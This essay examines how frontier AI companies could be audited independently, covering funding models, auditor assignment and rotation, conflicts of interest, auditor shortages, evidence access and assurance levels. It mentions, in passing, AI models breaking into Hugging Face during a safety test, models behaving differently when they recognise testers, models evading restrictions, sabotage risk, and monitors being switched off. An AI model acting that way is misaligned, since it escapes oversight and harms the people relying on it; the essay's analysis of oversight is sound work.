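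The back-checks had still not begun in 2019. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, a funder of the study, reports that officials were reviewing the audit reports instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. They gave no reason, but 3ie suspects a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

India's state auditor, the CAG, later examined the reports on 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution, describes mismatches between the auditors' figures and those from government inspections and continuous monitors. Only six of the reports estimated total pollution, and five of those estimates were wrong. Emissions vary from day to day, so a mismatch doesn't prove that an auditor lied, but back-checks would have helped to show whether one had.

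Gujarat thus adopted about half of what the experiment had tested, and no study seems to have measured how well that half works. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but decided against them. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors and leave fees to later guidelines. Another clause seems to contradict this requirement by mentioning audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the business under audit.

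### Appointed auditors in Italy and South Korea

Nobody appears to have repeated the Gujarat experiment, but Italy and South Korea have also taken some of the choice of auditor away from the audited party.

In 2011 Italy began assigning the auditors of town budgets at random instead of letting mayors appoint them. Each town switched when its auditor's term ended, while the rest of the reform took effect everywhere at once (Accounting Today, *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*). Researchers could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns that hadn't yet. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that random assignment led to larger budget surpluses and debt repayments, mainly because towns became better at raising tax revenue. The effect lasted and was strongest where auditors had been most at risk of capture by the mayor.

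The Italian study is better than the Gujarat experiment at isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. It measures the towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the audits, but it is good evidence that assigning auditors can help without the other changes made in Gujarat.

Under a system that began in 2019, South Korean companies choose their own auditor for six years, and then the regulator appoints one for the next three. Kim and Kim link this system to better financial reporting, but they judge quality mainly by how much companies smooth their reported earnings, which is an indirect measure. In Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*, companies object to similar findings, arguing that appointed auditors may be allowing fewer legitimate accounting methods.

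The average audit fee for a listed company also rose, from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. New standards for audit hours probably explain part of the increase, but companies also complained of having to pay whatever their appointed auditor demanded. Gujarat avoided this problem by fixing the fee beforehand. Other systems in which companies can't refuse their auditor should also prevent the auditor from setting its own fee.

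### Who could pay for AI audits

Organisations that assess AI companies now live on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from those companies. Brundage and colleagues want progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, but they don't yet recommend a model because there is so little evidence. These are the main candidates:

| Who pays | Why it could help | New or remaining conflict | Evidence |
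|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, within limits | It is quick to arrange, and an auditor with many clients can afford to lose one | The auditor still wants the company to rehire it | Gujarat's old rules didn't prevent false reports |
| All AI companies, through a levy and a common pool | No single company can reward or punish its auditor | The companies may gain control of the pool | The Gujarat experiment used a pool, though research funds filled it |
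| A government, from a regulator's budget | The auditor has no commercial client to please | Ministers may protect a favoured industry or cut the budget | Gujarat cut its regulator's staff while the workload grew |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care only about the losses they cover | Very little so far |
| Customers or investors | They want to know about risks to themselves | They may ignore harm to others, and each would prefer that someone else paid | Most ESG raters work this way, and other business ties still bias some of them |
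| Philanthropists | The auditor doesn't depend on the company for money | Donors have their own opinions and investments, and can stop giving | Nonprofits such as METR have published critical reviews, but still need the companies' permission to see evidence |

A limit on the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one client is hard to apply when there are so few AI companies. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often set this limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get 16.7% of its fees from every client and break both limits. A large accounting firm could easily comply, but a small group that specialises in testing advanced models could not.

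Making the client pay before the result is known helps a little. In 2008, credit-rating agencies agreed to charge this way in a settlement with New York's attorney general. A client then can't withhold the fee after a bad rating, but it can still hire another agency next time.

An auditor funded from a government budget has no client, but its funding may not keep up with its workload. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of permits that Gujarat's regulator had granted under three main pollution laws more than tripled, while the number of samples it analysed rose by only a quarter. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the regulator's posts.

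Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as payers. Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate findings about everyday accidents. But if a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $500 million or $50 billion, so it has little reason to pay an auditor to find out which is more likely. It could also respond to an alarming audit by excluding AI from its policies, which would protect only the insurer.

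### Why companies buy some ratings and investors buy others

Lovo and Olivier explain why companies usually pay for credit ratings but investors pay for most ESG ratings. Their model also suggests which AI companies would volunteer to pay for an audit.

In the model, nobody knows a company's emissions until a rater measures them, and only some investors care about them. The rater can sell its report to the company, in which case everyone learns the result, or sell it privately to investors.

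When most investors care about a company's emissions, those investors own most of its shares. Not knowing the emissions makes the shares riskier for them, so a public rating raises the price they will pay, on average. The company is therefore willing to buy the rating.

When few investors care about ESG, the others determine the share price, and those who do care tend to find it too high and bet that it will fall. A rating makes that bet less risky, so they bet more, and the price drops. The company therefore won't pay for such a rating, but the concerned investors will.

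A public rating raises the expected share price if

expected emissions < (risk aversion × variance of the company's earnings) ÷ (1 − share of investors who care)

Suppose risk aversion times variance is 0.3. If 40% of investors care, the limit is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. If 90% care, it is 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3, so a company with six times the emissions would gain from a rating. Credit ratings are the extreme case, because every investor cares whether a borrower will default.

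If AI audits work similarly, companies that people expect to be safe will pay for them and companies that people expect to be dangerous will refuse, so a voluntary market would miss the companies that most need an audit. Lovo and Olivier similarly predict that the most polluting industries will oppose compulsory disclosure most strongly.

Selling audits to investors or customers has a different drawback. In the model, investors who buy the report reveal some of what they know when they trade, so others can learn from the share price for free. Each new subscriber makes the report less valuable to the rest, so the rater does best by limiting how many investors can read it. A report with few readers would be little help to strangers whom an unsafe AI system might harm.

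The model assumes that the rater always tells the truth, so it can't show which arrangement produces more honest ratings. It predicts that companies cut their emissions more when they expect a rating, whoever pays for it.

### What a levy would raise

A levy paid into a common pool comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, and it would cost AI companies little. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to Fortune. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $50 million a year from OpenAI alone.

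The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million (about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound), according to Brundage and colleagues. OpenAI's levy would cover 58% of that budget, and a rate of 0.17% would cover all of it.

Deciding what to charge the other companies in the accord is harder, because some of them earn much of their revenue outside AI. Under a levy on total revenue, a company with $400 billion in revenue, mostly from advertising, would pay eight times as much as OpenAI for what might be a similar audit. A levy on AI revenue alone would be fairer, but a company that builds AI into its search engine could keep disputing how much of its revenue comes from AI.

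A simpler approach would be to decide what the audits should cost and then divide the bill among the companies, for instance half equally and half according to each company's spending on AI computing. This would also avoid a new conflict of interest, since every auditor would benefit from the industry's growth if the audit budget rose automatically with AI revenue.

Who runs the pool matters more than the exact rate. If AI company representatives set the fees and appoint the auditors, the auditors will still have to please the industry, even if no single company can dismiss them. A public body or an independent board should do both. Since the accord is voluntary, a company could also stop contributing when an audit went badly. Until a law requires payment, companies could make their commitment more credible by paying for several years in advance.

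### Random assignment with very few auditors

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, so a plant couldn't easily predict which one it would get. Far fewer groups can audit an advanced AI model. Suppose there are six, and a board wants to draw one of them for a particular company:

| What the board knows | Auditors left | Company's chance of guessing the result |
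|---|---|---|
| Six auditors qualify | 6 | 17% |
| Two of them sell consulting to the company | 4 | 25% |
| One has a major donor who owns shares in the company | 3 | 33% |
| One is fully occupied with another AI company | 2 | 50% |
| One has just finished a term at this company | 1 | 100% |

In the last row, too few candidates remain for a draw. Even with two or three, the company could try to win favour with all of them before the draw.

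Having the board choose the auditor instead of the company would still help, because auditors would have less reason to build a reputation for leniency. This is true whether the board draws lots or uses its judgment. With so few candidates, judgment may be better, because the board can match an auditor's skills to the company's main risks. The board should publish its reasons, since a company that can't choose its auditor may lobby the board.

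Conflict-of-interest rules can also give the choice of auditor back to the company. A company that feared a particular auditor could offer it a small consulting contract, and the board would then have to exclude that auditor. To prevent this, auditors should have to refuse consulting work from any AI company to stay on the list.

The board could also appoint different auditors for different parts of the job. An auditor that has advised a company on security can't check its security, but might still be able to test its model for dangerous biological knowledge. This would leave more candidates for each part, but it should be a last resort because the auditor would still want to keep the company as a client.

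### How long an auditor should stay

If a company can neither end an auditor's fixed term early nor renew it, the auditor can't lose the contract by writing an adverse report. The auditor may still hope for consulting work afterwards, and its staff may hope for jobs at the company. This is why Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction.

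The board should be able to dismiss an auditor for leaking secrets or hiding a conflict of interest, but never for an adverse finding. If the company ends the audit early by refusing to cooperate, the auditor should receive its full fee and the board should announce what happened. An auditor that resigns should have to explain why. Otherwise, a company could quietly drive an auditor out by making the work unpleasant.

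Rotation prevents an auditor from growing too close to a company, but each new auditor has to learn how the company works. If that takes four months, it uses up a third of a one-year term, 11% of a three-year term and under 6% of a six-year term. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year for complex clients. In Italy, random assignment also brought greater benefits where auditors had more expertise.

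Rotation does little by itself if the company can choose the next auditor. Gujarat's old three-year limit didn't stop false reports. South Korea also required companies to change auditors every six years, then turned to appointed auditors when scandals continued, according to Asia Business Daily's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System After New External Audit Act*.

A three-year limit seems a reasonable first guess for AI companies, though nobody has tested it. The incoming auditor could work alongside the outgoing one for the last few months, so that it doesn't have to rely on the company to explain everything. The limit should apply to the lead reviewers as well as their employer, because in such a small field they could easily change firms and return to the same client.

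## Finding enough qualified auditors

Random assignment, rotation and bans on consulting all reduce the number of auditors a company can use, which is already small. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists four outside groups that will work with the company: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against the people who run them, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models. Few other organisations could replace any of the four.

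### What a shortage does to audits

A shortage of qualified auditors makes each one depend on a few clients. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies share unreleased models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

Having few qualified auditors makes a bad one hard to remove. Suppose six auditors can each do four audits a year, and the AI companies need 22. If an oversight body suspends one auditor, the other five can do only 20, and two audits won't happen. The body may decide that a doubtful audit is better than none and only warn the auditor.

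American prosecutors faced a similar choice with accountants. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, leaving four giant accounting firms instead of five. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted in 2005 that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters, the government made it pay $456 million but deferred the prosecution. Many observers thought fear of losing another firm played a part. Verra, with 33 verifiers on its list, could more easily suspend four of them, whereas suspending four AI auditors could remove every group on OpenAI's list.

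A carbon project gets no credits until it finds a verifier, but an AI company can release its model without an auditor. When auditors are scarce, the AI audit therefore gets shorter to fit the release date. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers were getting days with a new model instead of weeks. They often shared one connection to it and reached the usage limit before they could run large tests.

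### Why more auditors may not help

More auditors would ease the shortage, but they would also give a company more chances to find a lenient one. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of being lenient, independently of the others:

| Auditors to choose from | Chance that at least one is lenient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 6 | 74% |
| 10 | 89% |

If a board draws the auditor by lot, the company's chance of getting a lenient one stays at 20%, however many there are.

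The carbon market had far more competition than AI auditing has. Verra's registry held 2,485 projects, about 75 per listed verifier, so a verifier that lost one client could look for others. Most of the verifiers still approved at least one of the overstated projects in Giles and Coglianese's study.

Competition on price can do similar damage. Suppose a thorough audit takes 24 months of one person's work and a quick review of the company's documents takes two. The thorough auditor has to charge about 12 times as much. If either report will satisfy a customer's legal department, the thorough auditor will probably lose the contract or do less work, as some of the underpaid auditors in Gujarat did.

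Competition seems to have worked better among ESG raters, whose disagreements fell after Sustainalytics entered the market. But most of their customers were investors, who had a use for better information.

### When larger firms buy the specialists

Larger firms can also buy up the small specialists in a field. Li and colleagues report 11 acquisitions of ESG raters between 2017 and 2019. The buyers included Moody's, S&P, MSCI, Morningstar, Thomson Reuters and ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote. They could offer the raters more money and data, but some of them also sold services to the companies being rated, which seems to have biased the ratings at Moody's and S&P.

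An AI company could buy its auditor. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. If the sale had gone through, Goodfire could no longer have assessed OpenAI independently, and OpenAI's rivals would probably have stopped sharing secrets with it. An audit contract should therefore bar the company from buying the auditor during the audit and for some years afterwards. Otherwise the auditor's owners may hope for an offer while its staff are writing the report.

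### How many people can do the work

METR lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff on its website, in addition to its leadership and policy staff. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an undated charity profile under METR's legal name, puts its expenses at $8.2 million. The UK AI Security Institute, which helps fund METR, has more than 100 technical staff and a budget about ten times METR's expenses.

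The rest of the field is harder to count. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, and Transluce is sending a team for six weeks. Goodfire's work will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, so it may not belong in a count of auditors. AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, mainly develops ideas and standards for audits. The people outside AI companies who test advanced models full time probably number in the hundreds.

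Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project that will use two person-years to study whether one company's models try to undermine the controls on them. If a full audit covered five subjects of that size, one round of audits at the six companies in the White House accord would take roughly 60 person-years, and two rounds a year would take 120. METR's 25 technical staff, working on nothing else, could complete about 40% of one round in a year.

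Particular skills are also in short supply, which the total doesn't show. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the team that built the system. An expert on biological weapons, for example, can't stand in for someone who understands the training code.

Testing materials also cost money. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a harder test of hacking ability would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. At those prices, forty would cost $2 million to $4 million, between a quarter and a half of METR's expenses as listed in the charity profile.

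An August article in Fortune (2026) argues that talent isn't what is missing and mentions organisations such as METR, although it also says that most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. Enough skilled people work outside those companies to do a few good audits. Regular audits of every company would probably need many more, and the quickest way to get them is to recruit from the companies being audited.

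### What accounting, security and consulting firms would add

| Newcomer | What it brings | What it is likely to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting and assurance firms | Experience with internal controls, evidence and professional standards | Knowledge of how models behave and how people misuse them |
| Security-testing firms | Practice at breaking into well-defended systems | Experience with problems specific to AI, such as poisoned training data |
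| Consultancies and defence contractors | Many staff, and enough clients to survive losing one | Freedom from other business with AI companies or governments |
| University researchers | Technical skill, and an income that doesn't depend on audits | Audit experience, and sometimes distance from a future employer |

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each know things the other doesn't, and that neither is automatically able to assess every part of an AI system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and so has an interest in such firms having a role, but the argument seems right. For example, an accountant may notice that nobody recorded who approved a release, while a model tester may notice that the tests behind the approval were too easy.

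The AICPA, the main American accountants' body, has begun a joint service with AIUC, an AI insurance company. It pairs an accountant's examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The arrangement could be worth copying, but being able to tell whether a business's AI agent is reliable doesn't necessarily qualify a firm to judge whether an advanced model would help someone build a weapon.

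Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Axios that many evaluations measure performance but not things like how often a model introduces security flaws into software. Newcomers may therefore notice gaps that specialists have got used to.

Large firms depend less on any one client, but they often sell other services. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators working inside AI companies should have no other significant commercial business with them. That would rule out even a consultancy with many experts if it earns a lot from other work for the company.

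### The dispute over friends, spouses and former colleagues

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, during a safety test. METR investigated, and by September critics were questioning its independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

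METR has said it takes no funding from these companies, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that people from AI companies were well suited to testing models.

METR's answer about the dates matters because it means the investigator had no spouse on the board at the time. But a rule that covered only current posts would be too weak, since people usually discuss an appointment before they take it up. The community is also small, as METR says, which explains why the ties exist but doesn't make them less of a problem.

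An auditor's job history doesn't show whether they will be biased for or against a former employer. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop AI evaluations. She told TIME that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees. Other former employees may still have friends there, or hope to return.

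Critics also attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members worry about an AI catastrophe. Unlike friends at a company, who might make an auditor too lenient, a strong prior belief in catastrophe might make an auditor too severe. A ban on such beliefs would be hard to define and would exclude many people who know the subject best, so it makes more sense to have auditors with different views examine the same evidence. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies to bring in several evaluators and let them explain where their conclusions differ.

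Ties can also form during the audit. Chiodo worries that auditors who work on a company's premises and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

Disclosure rules catch only some conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, is too relaxed about family and friends and that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In an invented example, an evaluator is assessing the company he founded with his sister when she offers him a job there at four times his salary. He has no current job at the company to declare. An audit firm should therefore ask its staff about their work over the last few years, their close relatives and any job they are discussing, and ask again during the audit.

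### How long people should wait before changing sides

A cooling-off period makes people wait between working for a company and auditing it, in either order. This reduces conflicts of interest, but it also reduces the number of available auditors. Suppose 100 people can lead a certain kind of test, and 40 of them have left an AI company in the past two years, including 15 who left OpenAI. A two-year wait before auditing any AI company would leave 60 people eligible to audit OpenAI, while a wait that applied only to former employers would leave 85.

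The narrower ban looks better to start with, although someone who has just left OpenAI may be biased about its rivals too. Shares need a separate rule, because people often keep them after they leave. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They also suggest that where a long wait would exclude too many people, recent employees could do a specific technical task under someone else's direction. For example, a recent employee could explain how a training system works without deciding whether it is safe.

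Requiring auditors to wait before joining a company they have audited stops them from writing a favorable report and starting a job there a month later. The wait doesn't reduce the number of auditors today, but it may put off recruits who want to keep the option of such a move. Audit firms might have to pay people during the wait, as some employers do when they stop departing staff from joining a competitor.

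The company under audit shouldn't decide who has a conflict of interest. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, each person who takes part needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as for security and confidentiality. The company has good reasons to check who enters its offices, but when few people have a particular skill, turning down two of them may be enough to remove the toughest critics. The company should give its reasons for any rejection to an outside board that can overrule it.

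### Joint teams and accreditation by specialism

No single firm needs to have every skill an audit requires. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting people in basic audit skills first and then in specialties such as biosecurity, information security or testing what models can do. People without accreditation could still do limited technical tasks. This would open the field to university researchers, who often have the technical skills but have never done an audit.

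A lead auditor would then assemble specialists from several organisations. An accounting firm might examine how the company makes decisions, a security firm might try to steal the model, and a group like METR might test the model. The lead auditor should be responsible for the whole audit, because otherwise each firm can blame the others for anything the audit missed. It should also see all the results. For example, the security firm may find that an outsider could switch off the system that monitors the model, and the people judging the model's safety need to know that.

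A large firm could sign an audit report while a subcontractor does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings, and they think signatures may be appropriate for AI audits too. The report could also state who did each part and how long it took.

Accreditation requires standards to assess auditors against. The bill in ETO AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* would require auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards", but AI safety auditing has hardly any. It would also require them to describe their procedures in enough detail for a third party to assess, which is more practical for now. Under the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before doing any audit the bill covers. A public list of enrolled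 auditors would at least make it easier to count how many work in the field.

The people who write the standards come from the same small community as the auditors. The paper by Brundage and colleagues has 48 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four groups on OpenAI's list. These staff know the work, and not every author endorses every proposal. Still, people outside both the AI companies and the auditing groups should help decide who qualifies, since existing auditors could benefit from rules that keep newcomers out.

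### What governments should do themselves

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined who carries out audits in nine American regimes, including aviation, finance and medical software. It divided the work into designing the audit, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. Public bodies tended to do more of this work themselves when the information was secret, checking was expensive, the risks were poorly understood or a failure could hurt outsiders. In aviation, government staff are heavily involved at every stage. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

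Applied to AI, this approach would have public bodies take part directly in the most dangerous tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors, under public oversight, could examine a company's governance and security and run tests that need no inside access. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees for its part, though they call the estimate rough. The case studies describe who does the work but don't measure how well they do it.

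Brundage and colleagues prefer to leave most audits to private organisations, with governments setting minimum requirements and punishing negligence. They doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to hold too much power over AI. The example of the UK AI Security Institute suggests that a government can hire well if it tries, but Gujarat's regulator lost posts while its workload grew.

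The two positions overlap a good deal, and the shortage of experts strengthens the case for dividing the work between public and private auditors. Only a few people can safely run a test that might reveal how to make a biological weapon, so it would be wasteful for every private auditor to recruit its own team. One public team could run such tests for all the AI companies. Private auditors could do the rest, so that a minister who wanted to protect a company couldn't stop every investigation at once.

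### Introducing audits no faster than auditors can do them

Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners. Suppose a full round of audits takes 60 person-years of work, and auditors can supply 30 person-years annually now, with that capacity growing by half every year. They could supply 68 after two years, enough for one round a year, and 152 after four, enough for two. If a law required two rounds a year immediately, each audit would get a quarter of the time it needed.

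With 30 person-years, auditors could thoroughly cover 15 of the 30 combinations of company and subject in one round, which would be better than covering all 30 badly. Regulators could begin with the most advanced models and the subjects where a mistake would do the most harm, and disclose which combinations they had left out. Brundage and colleagues also recommend auditing at different depths, with AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading companies. AAL-2 requires more inside access and less trust in the company's word.

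The law should set the dates for each step from the start, because AI companies could otherwise benefit from keeping auditors scarce. For example, a company that hired an auditor's best people might delay its own audit. If no private auditor is free by the deadline, a public body could do the audit and charge the company.

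## Access to evidence and the right to publish

Even a well-qualified auditor with no conflicts of interest can judge only the evidence it sees. ESG raters mostly see what companies disclose. Carbon verifiers see the project developer's documents and whatever the developer shows them on a short visit. AI companies can also decide what their auditors see, unless a law or contract requires them to give access.

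### What checkers missed when the client supplied the evidence

Companies can learn what an ESG rater looks for and report accordingly. When they are allowed to engage with the rater during the rating process, they report better performance on the criteria the rater has begun to emphasise. These improvements look cosmetic, because they don't predict any change in what the companies do.

American livestock farms can earn carbon credits by cutting methane emissions from manure. Transparency International U.S. describes how verifiers approved such credits based on project documents with inflated assumptions about how much methane the farms would otherwise have emitted and how they would manage the manure in future.

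Investors can't always rely on past ESG ratings to stay the same. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, compared data they had downloaded from the rater Refinitiv in September 2018 and September 2020. They found that Refinitiv had made widespread changes to its past ratings and was still making them. According to Liang (2021), in *Discussion of "Rewriting History II"*, 87% of the observations had been downgraded between the two downloads, and Refinitiv often didn't announce such changes. Higher ESG scores were linked to better stock returns in the rewritten data but not in the original data, which investors had used at the time.

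A rater that changes an old score should keep the original available, even when it has a good reason for the change, such as correcting an error. An AI auditor should do the same. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, so readers can compare the two.

### What an AI auditor needs to see

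| Evidence | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The model with its safeguards on | How hard it is to misuse the product that customers get |
| The model with its safeguards off | What it could do if someone stole it or got round the safeguards |
| Internal test results, including abandoned tests | Whether the company published a fair selection |
| Logs of use by staff and customers | How the model behaves in ordinary work |
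| Board and committee records | Who knew about a risk and who approved the release |
| Interviews with staff | What the documents leave out, and which other documents to ask for |

Brundage and colleagues add the model's internal workings, its training and the way the company divides its computing power between projects.

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors with a million documents get as little done as auditors with none, and that they mainly need access to people. The auditor should choose whom to interview and be able to talk to them without a manager in the room.

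Models can behave differently when they recognise a tester, so an auditor also needs many logs of ordinary use. If a model tries to get round a restriction in one of every 10,000 sessions, an auditor who reads 1,000 sessions at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance. Software can search that many, but the auditor has to draw the sample, because even a very large one proves little if the company picks the sessions. Logs also can't replace tests, because sampling past use doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems, as Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce points out.

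Auditors and AI companies both have information to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that evaluators need to keep some test questions private, since a company that has seen them could train its model to pass. Keeping them private is harder when the auditor works on the company's equipment. The company also needs to know that the auditor won't leak its information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

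### What evaluators could see in January 2026 and what they can see now

METR conducted its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to disclose its findings. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products. Companies that gave assessors more access did so under individual contracts, whose terms were rarely public, and these companies could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

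A few groups now get much more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR could test internal models, read the reasoning the models wrote before answering, and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report.

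By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

All of this access is voluntary, which discourages auditors from pressing for more, and a company can give access to one evaluator while refusing another. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

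### What each AI Assurance Level takes on trust

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ largely in how much the auditor has to take on trust. They also differ in breadth. An AAL-1 audit mainly covers a particular system, while an AAL-2 audit covers risks across the company.

Suppose a company claims that no employee used a new model before the company had finished its safety tests. Brundage and colleagues don't use this example, but an audit of the claim might look like this at each level:

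| Level | What the auditor might do | What it would still take on trust | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Read the company's account and question the staff it puts forward | That the account and the answers are honest and complete | Yes; the best current practice as of January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Search the access logs and interview engineers of its own choosing | That the logs cover every computer and nobody has altered them | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
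| AAL-3 | Test the logging system and compare the logs with other records, such as electricity use | That the company hasn't faked all of these records consistently | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Account for all of the company's computing hardware as well | Nothing that could hide a significant deception | Not yet |

AAL-1 requires a lot of trust. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, METR (2025) obtained extra evidence from the company in writing and in conversation. It still had to assume that many of the answers were given in good faith, and its methods would not have held up if the company had tried to game the review.

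The access METR had in its autumn 2026 work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2. But the work focused on how much AI was speeding up research, while an AAL-2 audit would cover the company's risks much more broadly.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 need new technology as well as more cooperation. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund the research, and the leading companies to run early pilots. In the meantime, an auditor can state what it accepted without checking. This costs nothing and lets readers decide whether to accept it too.

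### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), the first step of Amodei's plan is for every leading AI company to let independent evaluators work inside it permanently. Anthropic would start at once, whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

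Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Under the proposal, Anthropic may redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to hold things back in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety".

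On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access, and METR published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic also named Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as evaluators and was in early talks with Hugging Face. When it announced the partnership with Accenture, Anthropic said such evaluators should be able to observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and speak directly to employees. Accenture is also the largest business user of Anthropic's coding tool, according to Stanciuc, so its position is quite different from METR's.

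Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, shares Chiodo's worry about evaluators who befriend the staff, and called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The experiments on unconscious bias make this worry plausible. METR's results so far are mildly reassuring, because one of them was unwelcome. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Still, capture would probably take longer than a few months to show.

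One precaution would be to split the team, so that the people inside the company collect the evidence and colleagues who have never worked there interpret it.

Access alone may not be enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations could achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo suggests that evaluators try to verify or disprove the company's own safety claims and publish the results. This makes it harder for a company to rely on vague claims, but evaluators could miss any danger the company makes no claim about. The auditor should therefore be free to add its own questions.

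### Who may redact, and who checks the redactions

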